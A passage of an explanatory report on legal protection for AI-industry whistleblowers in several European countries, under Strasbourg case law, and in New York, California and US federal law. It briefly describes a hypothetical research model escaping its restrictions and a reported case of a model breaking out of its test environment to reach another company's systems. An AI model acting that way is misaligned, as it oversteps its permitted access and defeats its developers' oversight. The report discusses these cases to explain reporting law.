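| Ireland | Employees, contractors, agency workers, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, directors and job applicants | The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission for unsafe consumer products; the Protected Disclosures Commissioner if the right authority is unclear | Compensation of up to five years' pay for dismissal; a criminal conviction for the person responsible |
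| United Kingdom | Employees, agency workers and many contractors, but generally not volunteers or, outside the health service, job applicants | Local authorities that enforce consumer protection law; the Information Commissioner for personal data | Compensation without an upper limit for dismissal, but no fine |
| Netherlands | Anyone who learned of the problem through work, including freelancers, volunteers and job applicants | The consumer and markets authority; the data protection authority; the House for Whistleblowers | Compensation, or a court order that annuls an unlawful dismissal |
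| Germany | Anyone who learned of the problem through work or while applying for it | The federal reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice | Compensation, and a fine of up to €50,000, or ten times as much for a company |

The Irish Commissioner can help anyone who can't tell which regulator deals with AI. *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2022), the Department of Public Expenditure & Reform's unofficial version of the amended law, describes the Commissioner as the "recipient of last resort" for certain reports.

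In Germany, a worker who complains directly to the AI regulator may not have made a protected report. The Bundesnetzagentur now supervises most AI systems and runs the central complaints office for breaches of the AI Act. But the 2026 law added the AI Act to the list of breaches without adding the Bundesnetzagentur to the list of external reporting offices. The safer course is to write to the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice. That office can demand information from the employer but cannot withdraw a product, so it passes the case to the authority that can.

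German employers also have a slightly easier task in court than the directive's preamble suggests. If a worker suffers a disadvantage after making a report and claims the report was the reason, the court presumes retaliation. The employer can rebut this by proving either that it had sufficiently justified grounds or that the report was not the reason. For example, a company that needed to cut a laboratory post, but chose the chemist who reported lead in toy paint partly because of that report, could try to win on the first ground alone.

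In Germany, a company that refuses to hire or promote someone because of a report may have to pay damages, but it does not have to give them the job or promotion. Workers can also have to pay damages themselves if they report false information through gross negligence. Someone who reports an alarming result without looking at the note beneath it about a broken instrument may be at risk, even if they did not mean to mislead anyone.

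Ireland's criminal penalties look the toughest, but they may be hard to apply. NEIWA reports that indirect retaliation, such as a stalled career, is especially difficult to prove in countries that treat retaliation as a crime. A worker who wants compensation can bring a civil claim instead.

### The chatbot engineer in four countries

Suppose the chatbot company could be in any of the four countries. In each one, the engineer messages managers to say that internal tests show the new version reinforces suicidal thoughts in some teenagers, and that the company should not release it next week.

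In Dublin, this is probably enough, because the engineer has test results, reasonably believes that they show a danger to users' health, and has told the employer. It makes no difference whether a chatbot is a product. It should also be enough in London, because protecting teenagers from self-harm is plainly in the public interest. But British courts expect a disclosure to contain facts, so the engineer should attach the results and not merely call the release irresponsible.

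In Amsterdam, the engineer should add that the managers have seen the results and intend to go ahead, because that decision is the improper conduct. The company might reply that it weighed the results carefully and concluded that the new version would help more teenagers than it harmed. If its records supported this, the engineer would have a harder case than in Dublin, where managers can create a danger even when they are careful.

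The message is riskiest in Munich because it does not mention a breach. The engineer should name the possible breaches of product safety law and the AI Act. The engineer should also use the company's internal reporting office, because German protection depends on using a recognised channel. With those changes the engineer would have a good claim to protection there too, even if a court later decided that a chatbot was not a product.

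The gap is wider for a danger that product law does not cover. For example, the engineer might find that a research model, which the company has no plans to release, repeatedly escapes its restrictions and could disrupt a nearby hospital's computers. Neither the AI Act nor general product safety law is likely to help with a model that never leaves the company. An engineer in Dublin or London could still report a likely danger to patients. In Munich the engineer would have to find some other breach, perhaps of criminal law, and the hospital might count as critical infrastructure.

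### Working in one country for a company in another

An employee's rights usually depend much more on where they work than on where the group has its headquarters. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, an employer and employee may choose which country's law governs their contract, but this choice cannot take away the mandatory protection of the country where the employee habitually works. An engineer who works in Dublin for an American group should therefore keep the protection of Irish law even if the contract specifies the law of California. A short assignment abroad does not change the habitual place of work.

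This can give members of the same team different protection. Suppose an Irish company employs one engineer in Dublin and another who works from home in Berlin, and both sign the same warning about a danger that breaks no law. Irish law can protect the Dublin engineer, but German law normally applies to the Berlin engineer, who may have no protection. If the Berlin engineer's contract specifies Irish law, however, that engineer may be able to argue for the protection of both countries' laws, because Rome I prevents employees from losing rights through a choice of law but doesn't prevent them from gaining any.

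British tribunals use a different test for people who work abroad. They ask whether the job has a strong enough connection with Great Britain, so someone who lives in Lisbon and works remotely for a London company cannot count on British protection.

Irish law covers wrongdoing wherever it occurs and whichever country's law applies to it, according to the Law Reform Commission. An engineer in Dublin can therefore report that a model trained in California endangers users in Brazil. The German law covers breaches at the worker's employer and at other organisations the worker deals with through the job. That should include an American parent company if the worker works with its staff.

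### What the Commission found in 2024

Some of these differences are deliberate, because the directive lets member states go further than the minimum, and others are mistakes. In July 2024 the European Commission published its assessment of the countries that had declared their laws complete by the end of 2023. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had met the December 2021 deadline. Ireland followed in 2022, and Germany and the Netherlands in 2023. The Commission had opened proceedings against all 24 member states that missed the deadline.

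It found that all member states had adopted the main provisions, but with errors in almost every part of the laws. Besides the narrow definitions of a breach and the mistakes over the burden of proof, several countries made workers report internally before they could go to an authority, which the directive does not allow. A few appeared to take the worker's motives into account. Some set penalties for retaliation too low to have much effect.

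Two findings are particularly relevant to AI. Several member states had failed to add laws that the EU put on the directive's list after adopting the directive, so there was already reason to worry that some would be slow to add the AI Act. About half had also made mistakes over what an authority must do with a report outside its remit, for example by leaving out the duty to pass it on within a reasonable time. Workers who report a danger from AI are more likely than most to choose the wrong authority, because many countries have only recently decided who supervises AI.

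The Commission assessed the text of the laws but had too little information to judge how they worked in practice. By April 2026 it had not taken any country to court over the content of its law, although none of the 27 member states fully complied, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). Workers therefore can't assume that defects in their national law will be fixed soon. Ireland has amended its law since first implementing the directive, and Nowers reports that the Netherlands is considering further reform.

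### Will the directive change?

The European Commission had until 17 December 2025 to report on how the directive had worked and whether to extend it, in particular to workers' health and safety. It was still collecting evidence four months later, and campaigners expected the final report by the end of 2026. The evaluation opened in 2025 with a call for evidence that drew 74 submissions. More than half came from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences, according to Nowers and Terracol.

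The members of NEIWA want a broader minimum that covers serious wrongdoing, because each country has extended the directive in its own way, which complicates cross-border cases. They also want authorities to have real enforcement powers, and guidance on measures such as suspending a dismissal while a court considers it. The EESC, which gathered evidence in five countries, heard from many people that the scope was too narrow on workplace matters.

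Adding workplace safety to the list would help the employee who reports fire risks in the battery factory, but not the engineer who reports a danger to customers that breaks no law. Only the broader category might protect the engineer.

Nowers and Terracol are among the campaigners who would rather not reopen the directive's text. They expect business groups to ask to raise the threshold for internal reporting channels from 50 employees to 250. An AI company with 100 staff could then close its channel. They would prefer the Commission to publish clearer guidance and take action against countries that have implemented the directive badly.

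It is reasonable to fear that revising the directive would weaken it, and better enforcement would probably help more whistleblowers than a new definition would. But better enforcement would not help people who report a lawful danger. Protecting them requires either revising the directive despite that risk or relying on each country to go further by itself.

Countries may also come under pressure not to go further than EU rules require. The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026) reports that the Commission is developing a "Pact against gold-plating". Gold-plating means adding national requirements to EU rules. The plan is general and may not affect whistleblower laws. Ireland could also point out that it protected warnings about danger five years before the directive existed. Germany's extra categories are more exposed to this pressure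 because it added them in the same law that carried out the directive, although the Commission had encouraged member states to extend their laws this way.

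## When may an employee in Europe go to an authority or the press?

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, an employee may report a breach to a public authority without telling the employer first. But an employee who goes to the press is usually protected only if an authority has failed to act, the danger to the public is too urgent to wait, or an authority is unlikely to help. The European Court of Human Rights has its own criteria, which can protect people who disclose harmful conduct even when that conduct is legal.

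### Employer or authority first?

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to encourage workers to report internally first when the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation. But workers may go straight to an authority. Someone who reports an unsafe toy directly to the product safety regulator has the same protection as someone who first waited three months for the toy company to reply. A report to a competent EU body, such as the AI Office, also counts as an external report.

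An internal report is often quicker, because a manager can postpone a release the same day. It makes less sense if the managers have already seen the evidence and decided to go ahead with the release, or if they might delete the evidence.

### The conditions for going public

To qualify for protection after a public disclosure, a worker still needs reasonable grounds to believe that there is a breach the directive covers. At least one of these further conditions must also apply:

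1. The worker reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and no appropriate action followed in time.
2. The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because there is an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
3. The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation.
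4. The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, because of the particular circumstances of the case.

To meet the first condition, a worker must have reported to an authority, not only to the employer. Suppose the authority acknowledges the report on 5 March. It then has until 5 June to give feedback, or until 5 September if the case justifies a longer period. If it has done nothing by then, the worker can go to the press. The directive doesn't define "appropriate action", so it is less clear whether the worker can do so if the authority investigated and concluded that the product was safe. A worker who published simply because they disagreed with that conclusion would be taking a considerable risk.

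The third condition concerns possible retaliation for reporting to an *authority*. Fear of an angry manager may not be enough, since authorities must keep the worker's identity confidential. The argument is stronger if only two people had access to the test results and the company could easily work out which of them made the report.

For the fourth condition, the directive gives the examples of a risk that someone will conceal or destroy evidence, and an authority that is colluding with the company or is itself involved. It is less clear whether the condition covers an honest authority that lacks the expertise to assess an AI model. A general complaint that regulators don't understand AI would probably fail. A worker might do better with evidence that this authority had recently refused to examine a similar product because it had nobody who could test it.

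These conditions do not apply to people who go directly to the press under specific national rules that protect freedom of expression, so a worker should check whether their country has such rules. A worker who speaks to a journalist anonymously and is later identified can still claim protection, but only if they met the conditions when they spoke.

### The French version

French law has a similar list, with some differences. According to Service-Public, an employee who reports to a designated authority such as the DGCCRF, the consumer protection directorate, can go public after three months without appropriate action. After a report to the Defender of Rights or the courts, the wait is six months. Both periods run from the acknowledgement, or from seven working days after the report if no acknowledgement arrives. An employee who may later want to speak to the press therefore has a reason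 to choose the DGCCRF.

The rule on danger is easier to meet for people who learned of the problem at work. They can rely on a danger to the general interest that is imminent *or* manifest, while others need one that is serious *and* imminent.

French law also allows public disclosure if a report to an authority would have no chance of success. This could help an employee who wants to warn about a product that is dangerous but legal. If no authority has the power to stop the product, the employee can argue that reporting to one would not have solved the problem. A court might still decide that the employee should have tried reporting to an authority first.

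#### Four decisions by the Defender of Rights

The Défenseur des droits gives examples of how it applies these rules when people ask whether they qualify as whistleblowers. Its opinions do not bind the courts but are a useful guide.

In one case, a public official posted a comment on their administration's intranet to expose an offence. Many people could read it, and the official had not first reported the offence internally or externally. The Defender treated the comment as a public disclosure that met none of the conditions, so the official could not claim whistleblower protection. An engineer could make the same mistake by posting alarming test results in a chat channel open to all 300 colleagues. The engineer should use the designated reporting channel, even though the chat may feel like an internal report.

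A message to many people isn't always a public disclosure. The Defender did not object when an employee told several hundred people that their personal data had been compromised, because data protection law required someone to inform them.

In another case, an employee told the press about a company practice that could cause irreversible harm to the environment and the people affected. The Defender considered the disclosure proportionate to the risk, so the employee kept their protection. The Defender reached a similar conclusion about an employee who exposed companies' misleading environmental claims, because that person could legitimately believe that publicity was the only effective way to raise the alarm.

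### Can a statistical risk be "imminent or manifest"?

These words fit a gas leak better than a product that harms a small proportion of its users. Suppose again that the chatbot makes a teenager's suicidal thoughts worse in one in 10,000 long conversations. May the engineer go straight to a journalist a week before release?

The first argument against relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. No particular teenager is about to come to harm, and a danger that appears only after someone has analysed thousands of conversations is hardly manifest. The second is that public disclosure is meant to be exceptional. Cars and painkillers also injure a small proportion of their users, and if a low risk spread across many customers were always enough, employees could take many ordinary products straight to the press.

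But a low rate can still produce harm quickly. If teenagers have 20,000 long conversations with the chatbot each day, the engineer should expect about two harmful ones a day and 14 in the first week. Nobody can predict which teenagers will be affected, but some almost certainly will be. Suicide is irreversible, and the directive gives a *risk* of irreversible damage as an example of an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. It also requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the breach *may* be such a danger. The objection about cars and painkillers is weaker than it looks, because the directive covers only breaches, and selling a product with an acceptable risk is not normally a breach.

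The broad reading seems better when a company's own tests have measured a grave harm and people will be exposed to it before an authority could act. The Defender's decision on environmental harm partly supports this reading, since such harm is often gradual.

An uncertain risk is a harder case. Suppose the engineer ran only 200 test conversations and found two harmful answers from the new version and one from the old. The difference could easily be due to chance. That result would be a good reason to alert the company or an authority, which could order more tests, but a poor basis for calling the danger manifest. If a solvent may cause cancer in twenty years, the disease is not imminent, but if the evidence is strong, the exposure that causes it may be happening now and be impossible to undo.

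Since it is unclear which reading a court would prefer, the engineer should send the results to an authority immediately, even if they also plan to speak to a journalist. This would start the three-month period and help show that they were not just seeking publicity.

### What the Strasbourg court protects

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, decides whether states have complied with the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, and states may have to protect it against private employers as well as public ones.

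The court set out its approach to whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* in 2008. Guja, the head of the press department at the prosecutor general's office, had lost his job for leaking two documents that showed a senior politician interfering in a criminal case. The court found a violation of Article 10. It identified six criteria, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026), a summary by its registry, lists in their current form:

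- **Channel:** could the employee have used a less public route?
- **Authenticity:** did the employee check the information as far as possible?
- **Good faith:** was the employee acting out of a grudge or for personal gain?
- **Public interest:** how important was it for people to know?
- **Detriment:** what harm did the disclosure cause?
- **Sanction:** how severe was the punishment?

The court considers all six together, so it is difficult to predict the result.

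*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) is particularly relevant to warnings about health. Heinisch, a nurse for elderly patients, was dismissed without notice after filing a criminal complaint about poor care, including a shortage of staff. The European Court of Human Rights found that the public interest in knowing about the poor care outweighed her employer's interest in its reputation, according to the court's factsheet *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024). The court also worried that the dismissal would discourage other nurses from speaking up for patients who often could not defend themselves.

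#### What *Halet* changed

The European Court of Human Rights refined the criteria in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 confidential documents, mostly tax returns of multinational companies. A colleague had already leaked other documents about PwC's work. The tax practices were legal, and a Luxembourg court fined Halet €1,000. In 2021 a chamber of the human rights court found no violation. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision by twelve votes to five, as Voorhoof (2023) explains in *Case Law Strasbourg Halet v Luxembourg Luxleaks Grand Chamber strengthens whistleblowers protection*.

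The judgment confirmed that Article 10 can protect disclosures about conduct that is legal but "reprehensible". *Heinisch* had already concerned shortcomings in care, but the court now stated the principle generally. It also ranked the kinds of information by public interest, which is normally greatest for unlawful conduct, lower for reprehensible conduct, and lowest for matters on which people disagree about whether there is any harm to the public.

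The court also accepted that it can be pointless to complain to a manager about a legal and normal part of the company's business. In such cases an employee may go outside the company directly, and to the media if necessary. The information does not have to be new either. The Luxembourg court had objected that the tax returns revealed no essential new information, but the Grand Chamber replied that it may take several warnings before anyone acts.

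Courts must now weigh all the harm that a disclosure causes, not only the harm to the employer, which could make things harder for whistleblowers. In *Halet*, this included harm to PwC's clients and to the public interest in preventing theft and maintaining professional secrecy. If an employee leaked users' conversations with a chatbot, it would include harm to those users.

#### Would this help someone who reports a lawful danger?

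The Strasbourg criteria come closer than the directive to protecting an employee who warns only that a product is dangerous. A company that knowingly releases a chatbot that worsens teenagers' suicidal thoughts may be acting reprehensibly even if no law forbids it. National courts have to take the criteria into account, and the Défenseur des droits says French whistleblower law should be interpreted in light of them.

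But the European Court of Human Rights' criteria are stricter than the directive in some respects. A grudge can count against an employee before the court, whereas motive is irrelevant under the directive. *Yo-Yo Back and Forth*, an article in *European Public Law*, criticises the court for applying its authenticity and good faith criteria inconsistently.

Employees also need to check their facts and choose their words carefully. In *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), a doctor who had accused a colleague of euthanasia lost because he had not verified the allegation as far as he could, although he had acted in good faith. In *Bathellier v. France*, an employee of an energy company wrote to the prefect about dilapidated electricity networks that could endanger the public. The court rejected the employee's complaint about the dismissal, partly because the letter exaggerated the problem and included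 personal remarks. An engineer should therefore write that the chatbot gave harmful answers in two out of 200 tests, rather than that it is killing children.

The greatest weakness of relying on the right to free expression is how long a case can take. In April 2010 a senior researcher at an Armenian chemical factory gave an interview to a journalist, and the factory dismissed him the next month. According to the legal research database Lexploria, one Armenian court found no trade secrets in the interview, but an appeal court found some, including information about staff salaries. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in the researcher's favour in *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024), more than 14 years after the dismissal. Miñarro Yanini argues in *La protección de las personas trabajadoras denunciantes de riesgos medioambientales* (2025) that a general right to free expression is a solution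 for workers who warn of environmental risks, but not the right one.

### Trade secrets, documents and confidentiality agreements

Most of what an AI developer knows about its models is confidential, and some of it is a trade secret. Under the directive, a worker may still disclose this information if they meet the conditions for protection and have reasonable grounds to believe disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. The company cannot then successfully sue them for disclosing trade secrets, breaching copyright or breaking data protection rules. An authority that receives trade secrets may use them only as far as proper follow-up requires.

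As under French law, the worker should apply the test of necessity to everything they send. Showing that a chatbot is unsafe probably doesn't require disclosing how the company trained it, even if the training method appears in the same report as the test results.

#### Taking copies

The directive also protects workers from liability for obtaining the information, unless they committed a "self-standing criminal offence" to get it, such as breaking into a manager's account. It is less clear whether this protection covers an engineer who is allowed to read a file but not to take it home, because national criminal law determines whether copying it is an offence.

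An employee who stole documents can still win at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Halet*, the court took the theft into account but still found that the conviction violated Article 10. It would be unwise to rely on this, however, since Halet had to fight through several courts first.

#### Signing away the right to speak

As in France, employers cannot use a contract to remove whistleblowers' rights under the directive. This applies to employment contracts, company policies and agreements to settle future disputes through private arbitration. If a company pays a departing engineer €50,000 to promise never to discuss the safety of its models, the engineer can still make a protected report to an authority, or a public disclosure that meets the directive's conditions.

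Confidentiality clauses still apply to everything else. If the engineer describes the model's design to a friend at a rival company, the directive does not provide a defence. The Strasbourg court also considers what the person disclosed and why. It found a violation when a Hungarian broadcaster dismissed a journalist who had broken a confidentiality clause by publishing a book that criticised his employer. It found no violation when an actor had to pay for revealing the terms of his own contract.

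### Secrets that the directive does not override

Neither the directive nor French law overrides the rules on classified information, legal and medical privilege or the secrecy of judges' deliberations. The directive also leaves member states free to protect their essential security interests. In France, a public disclosure that harms national defence or security gets no whistleblower protection.

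This could affect an engineer whose company tests models for the armed forces. If the results are classified, the engineer needs specialist legal advice before showing them to anyone not authorised to see them, even a product safety authority.

Legal privilege is more likely to cause problems in an ordinary company. Suppose its lawyers have written a memo on whether the chatbot's test results could lead to lawsuits. The engineer should leave the memo out of the report and send the test results, which should not become privileged just because a lawyer has read them.

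According to the Défenseur des droits, medical secrecy does not prevent people from reporting health risks as long as they do not reveal information that it protects. A teenager who tells an ordinary chatbot about their depression is not talking to a doctor, so medical secrecy probably does not apply. It may apply if a clinic uses the chatbot to treat patients.

Even where medical secrecy does not apply, users' real conversations are the most sensitive evidence an engineer is likely to hold. Removing names may not be enough, because a teenager who describes their school, family and illness could still be recognisable. Simulated conversations that show the same problem are much safer to share.

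The table is a rough guide for an employee who already meets the other conditions for protection.

| Material | In a report to an authority | In a disclosure to the press |
|---|---|---|
| Test results that show the danger | Include them, even if they are trade secrets | Include what people need to understand the danger |
| Details of how the company trained the model | Include only what helps to explain the danger | Usually leave them out |
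| Real users' conversations | Include a few relevant extracts without names, and say where the originals are | Describe the pattern, or use simulated conversations |
| Source code or the files that make up the trained model | Usually explain where the authority can inspect them | Leave them out |
| Advice from the company's lawyers | Leave it out | Leave it out |
| Classified information | Get specialist legal advice first | Do not disclose it without specialist legal advice |

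## How does United States law treat such warnings?

Legal protection for American employees who warn about a dangerous product depends largely on the state and the industry. New York protects workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. California generally requires a suspected violation of the law, and its 2025 law on advanced AI makes an exception only for certain staff who warn of a catastrophe. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering bills to protect AI workers nationwide but had passed none of them.

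### No general federal protection

Most leading AI developers employ their staff in the United States, and Bommasani and colleagues describe California as home to many of these developers. A researcher in San Francisco with an American contract will usually have to rely on federal and California law.

American employees have weaker protection against dismissal than most Europeans. In almost every state, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason unless a contract or a law forbids it. Courts in many states let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, but the limits of these claims vary and are hard to predict.

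The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, while private employees have several narrower statutes. One of these, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Congress passed it after the energy company Enron collapsed.

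Sayidali and colleagues give an example from 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability, broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

### Consumer products and cars

Two federal statutes protect employees who warn about particular kinds of product. Both date from before the current generation of chatbots.

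One federal law, 15 U.S.C. 2087, covers employees of companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products. They may tell their employer, the federal government or a state attorney general about anything they reasonably believe violates the laws that the Consumer Product Safety Commission enforces.

This protection is breach-based, but one of those laws brings it close to danger-based protection. Under that law, a company must immediately inform the Commission if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If a company's tests show that its new toaster can electrocute people and managers keep the results to themselves, an employee who reports the danger is also reporting a breach of this duty.

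It is doubtful whether this helps someone who works on a chatbot. The law defines a consumer product as an "article" for consumers' use, or a component of one. The AI inside a talking doll should qualify as a component, but "article" suggests a physical object. The Commission does not appear to have published guidelines that name chatbots as products, as the European guidelines do. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI to proceed, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. But, as in Europe, a decision about compensation doesn't settle what safety law covers.

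The second statute, 49 U.S.C. 30171, protects employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships who report a vehicle defect to their employer or the Department of Transportation. They don't have to identify a broken rule.

Software fits this statute much better. The federal road safety regulator stated in 2016 that its powers over defects cover vehicle software, so an engineer who finds that a driver-assistance system fails to detect motorcycles at night can report that as a defect. A chatbot built into the dashboard might be defective if it dangerously distracts drivers. But if it gives a passenger harmful advice about an eating disorder, the danger is unrelated to road safety, so the statute probably doesn't apply.

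Under both statutes, an employee has 180 days after the retaliation to complain to the Department of Labor. Someone who spends seven months trying to resolve the dispute with the company could lose the claim.

### New York: a substantial and specific danger

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law offers much broader protection. Since January 2022 it has covered current and former employees and many independent contractors. It protects them when they report an employer's practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

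The phrase also appears in the federal law for government employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), for example, a federal appeals court held that the law protected a warning by the head of the US Park Police that too few officers were patrolling a busy road and accidents had increased. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

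New York courts don't have to follow that decision, but its three factors are a sensible way to test a warning about AI. An employee who can show how often a chatbot worsens teenagers' suicidal thoughts, and how many teenagers use it, has a much better case than one who says that chatbots are bad for society without identifying a specific danger or its likelihood. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York's protection covers significant harm to even a single person.

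Section 740 is stricter than the EU's Whistleblower Directive about where to report first. Before going to a public authority, an employee must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor, unless the employee reasonably believes that one of these exceptions applies:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence;
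- telling the supervisor could endanger the welfare of a child;
- telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to someone;
- the supervisor already knows about the practice and will not correct it.

Section 740 protects reports to supervisors and public bodies, but not to journalists. An employee who suffers retaliation can seek reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs, as well as punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously.

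#### The attorney general's call for reports

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, encouraged workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. They can do so through a secure and confidential portal, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. James cited cybersecurity, economic and broader safety risks.

New York's attorney general can already act against companies with inadequate data security and bring claims over hacking under federal law. From 1 January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will also require large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report safety incidents. The attorney general will be able to sue developers that don't comply.

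The invitation matches the legal protection of people who work in New York fairly well, because Section 740 covers dangers as well as breaches of the law. An employee in California who uses the portal to report a danger that breaks no law may have no protection, because California law will normally govern any dispute with the employer. The attorney general may also have no power to stop a company from selling a product that is dangerous but lawful.

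### California: a breach, or a catastrophe

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects only reports of suspected legal violations. LawAI notes that the statute also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, adds some protection for people who work on the most advanced AI. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list is probably longer now, because companies have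 continued to train larger models.

#### New duties that employees can report

SB 53 created new legal duties, and any employee can report a breach of them under Section 1102.5. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it releases a model without running the tests it promised in that framework, it now breaks the law, which might not have been true before SB 53.

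Employees can also report a company that makes false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or that fails to tell the state about a critical safety incident. The company normally has 15 days to report such an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

#### Who can report a danger, and how large it must be

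SB 53 also protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Members of a safety team should qualify. Information security staff are a less clear case, though LawAI points out that unauthorised access to a model can be a critical safety incident, so preventing it is arguably part of managing that risk. A designer who notices an alarming test result while working on a chatbot's tone of voice probably falls outside the definition.

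The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

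1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

This threshold excludes many serious dangers. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths at different times and places might not qualify, because the deaths would not result from a single incident. A cyberattack that a criminal directs with the model's help would not qualify either, however large it was.

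Employees may also struggle to estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives competent instructions for making a nerve agent. The tester can describe the answers precisely but has little idea whether an attack would injure 30 people or 300. SB 53 requires only reasonable cause, so the tester doesn't need an exact figure, but LawAI worries that such a high threshold will deter people from speaking up.

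SB 53 applies only if the company has trained, or started to train, at least one very large model, but the employee can report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's general-purpose models, including smaller ones.

#### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report these dangers anonymously inside the company. It must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every three months, except with anyone whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

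LawAI found that, as SB 53 is worded, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, yet have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them.

Under SB 53, a covered employee can report outside the company to California's attorney general, including through a hotline, or to a federal authority. LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not expressly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

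#### Remedies

An employee who sues must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove that it would have acted the same way for legitimate and independent reasons. It must do so by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than courts usually require in civil cases. The employee's first step is harder than under the EU directive, where the court presumes that the report caused the harm.

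The court can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay reasonable legal fees.

According to LawAI, the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, while a large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

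#### Did late amendments weaken SB 53?

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have protected any employee who reported a "critical risk", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Under the final law, only covered employees are protected when they report dangers that break no law. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September 2025, lists further changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million. Some of the changes had appeared in print only the week before the analysis.

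*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. "Illusion" seems too strong, because SB 53 added breaches that every employee could report and gave safety staff a new right in California. But the criticism is reasonable for people outside the safety team, who got no new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

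Supporters have mainly defended the law as a whole. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) calls the law's rules "commonsense guardrails" that build public trust and encourage innovation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued the law would show that safety does not stifle success. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more ambitious bill the year before, so a narrower law may have been the only option.

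LawAI offers a more direct argument for limiting protection to covered employees: the people responsible for managing serious incidents are best placed to assess the risks, so their reports should be better informed. This is a reasonable argument for excluding sales staff, but not for excluding a contractor hired specifically to look for dangerous behaviour.

### What Congress might add

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect them if they report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

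The bill has three main versions or rivals.

| Proposal | What a worker could report | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Pending in the Senate |
| Amendment to the annual defence bill | Almost the same | Not yet law; Congress had not settled the final defence bill |
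| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | A violation of federal AI law | Divided into separate bills, none of them law |

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

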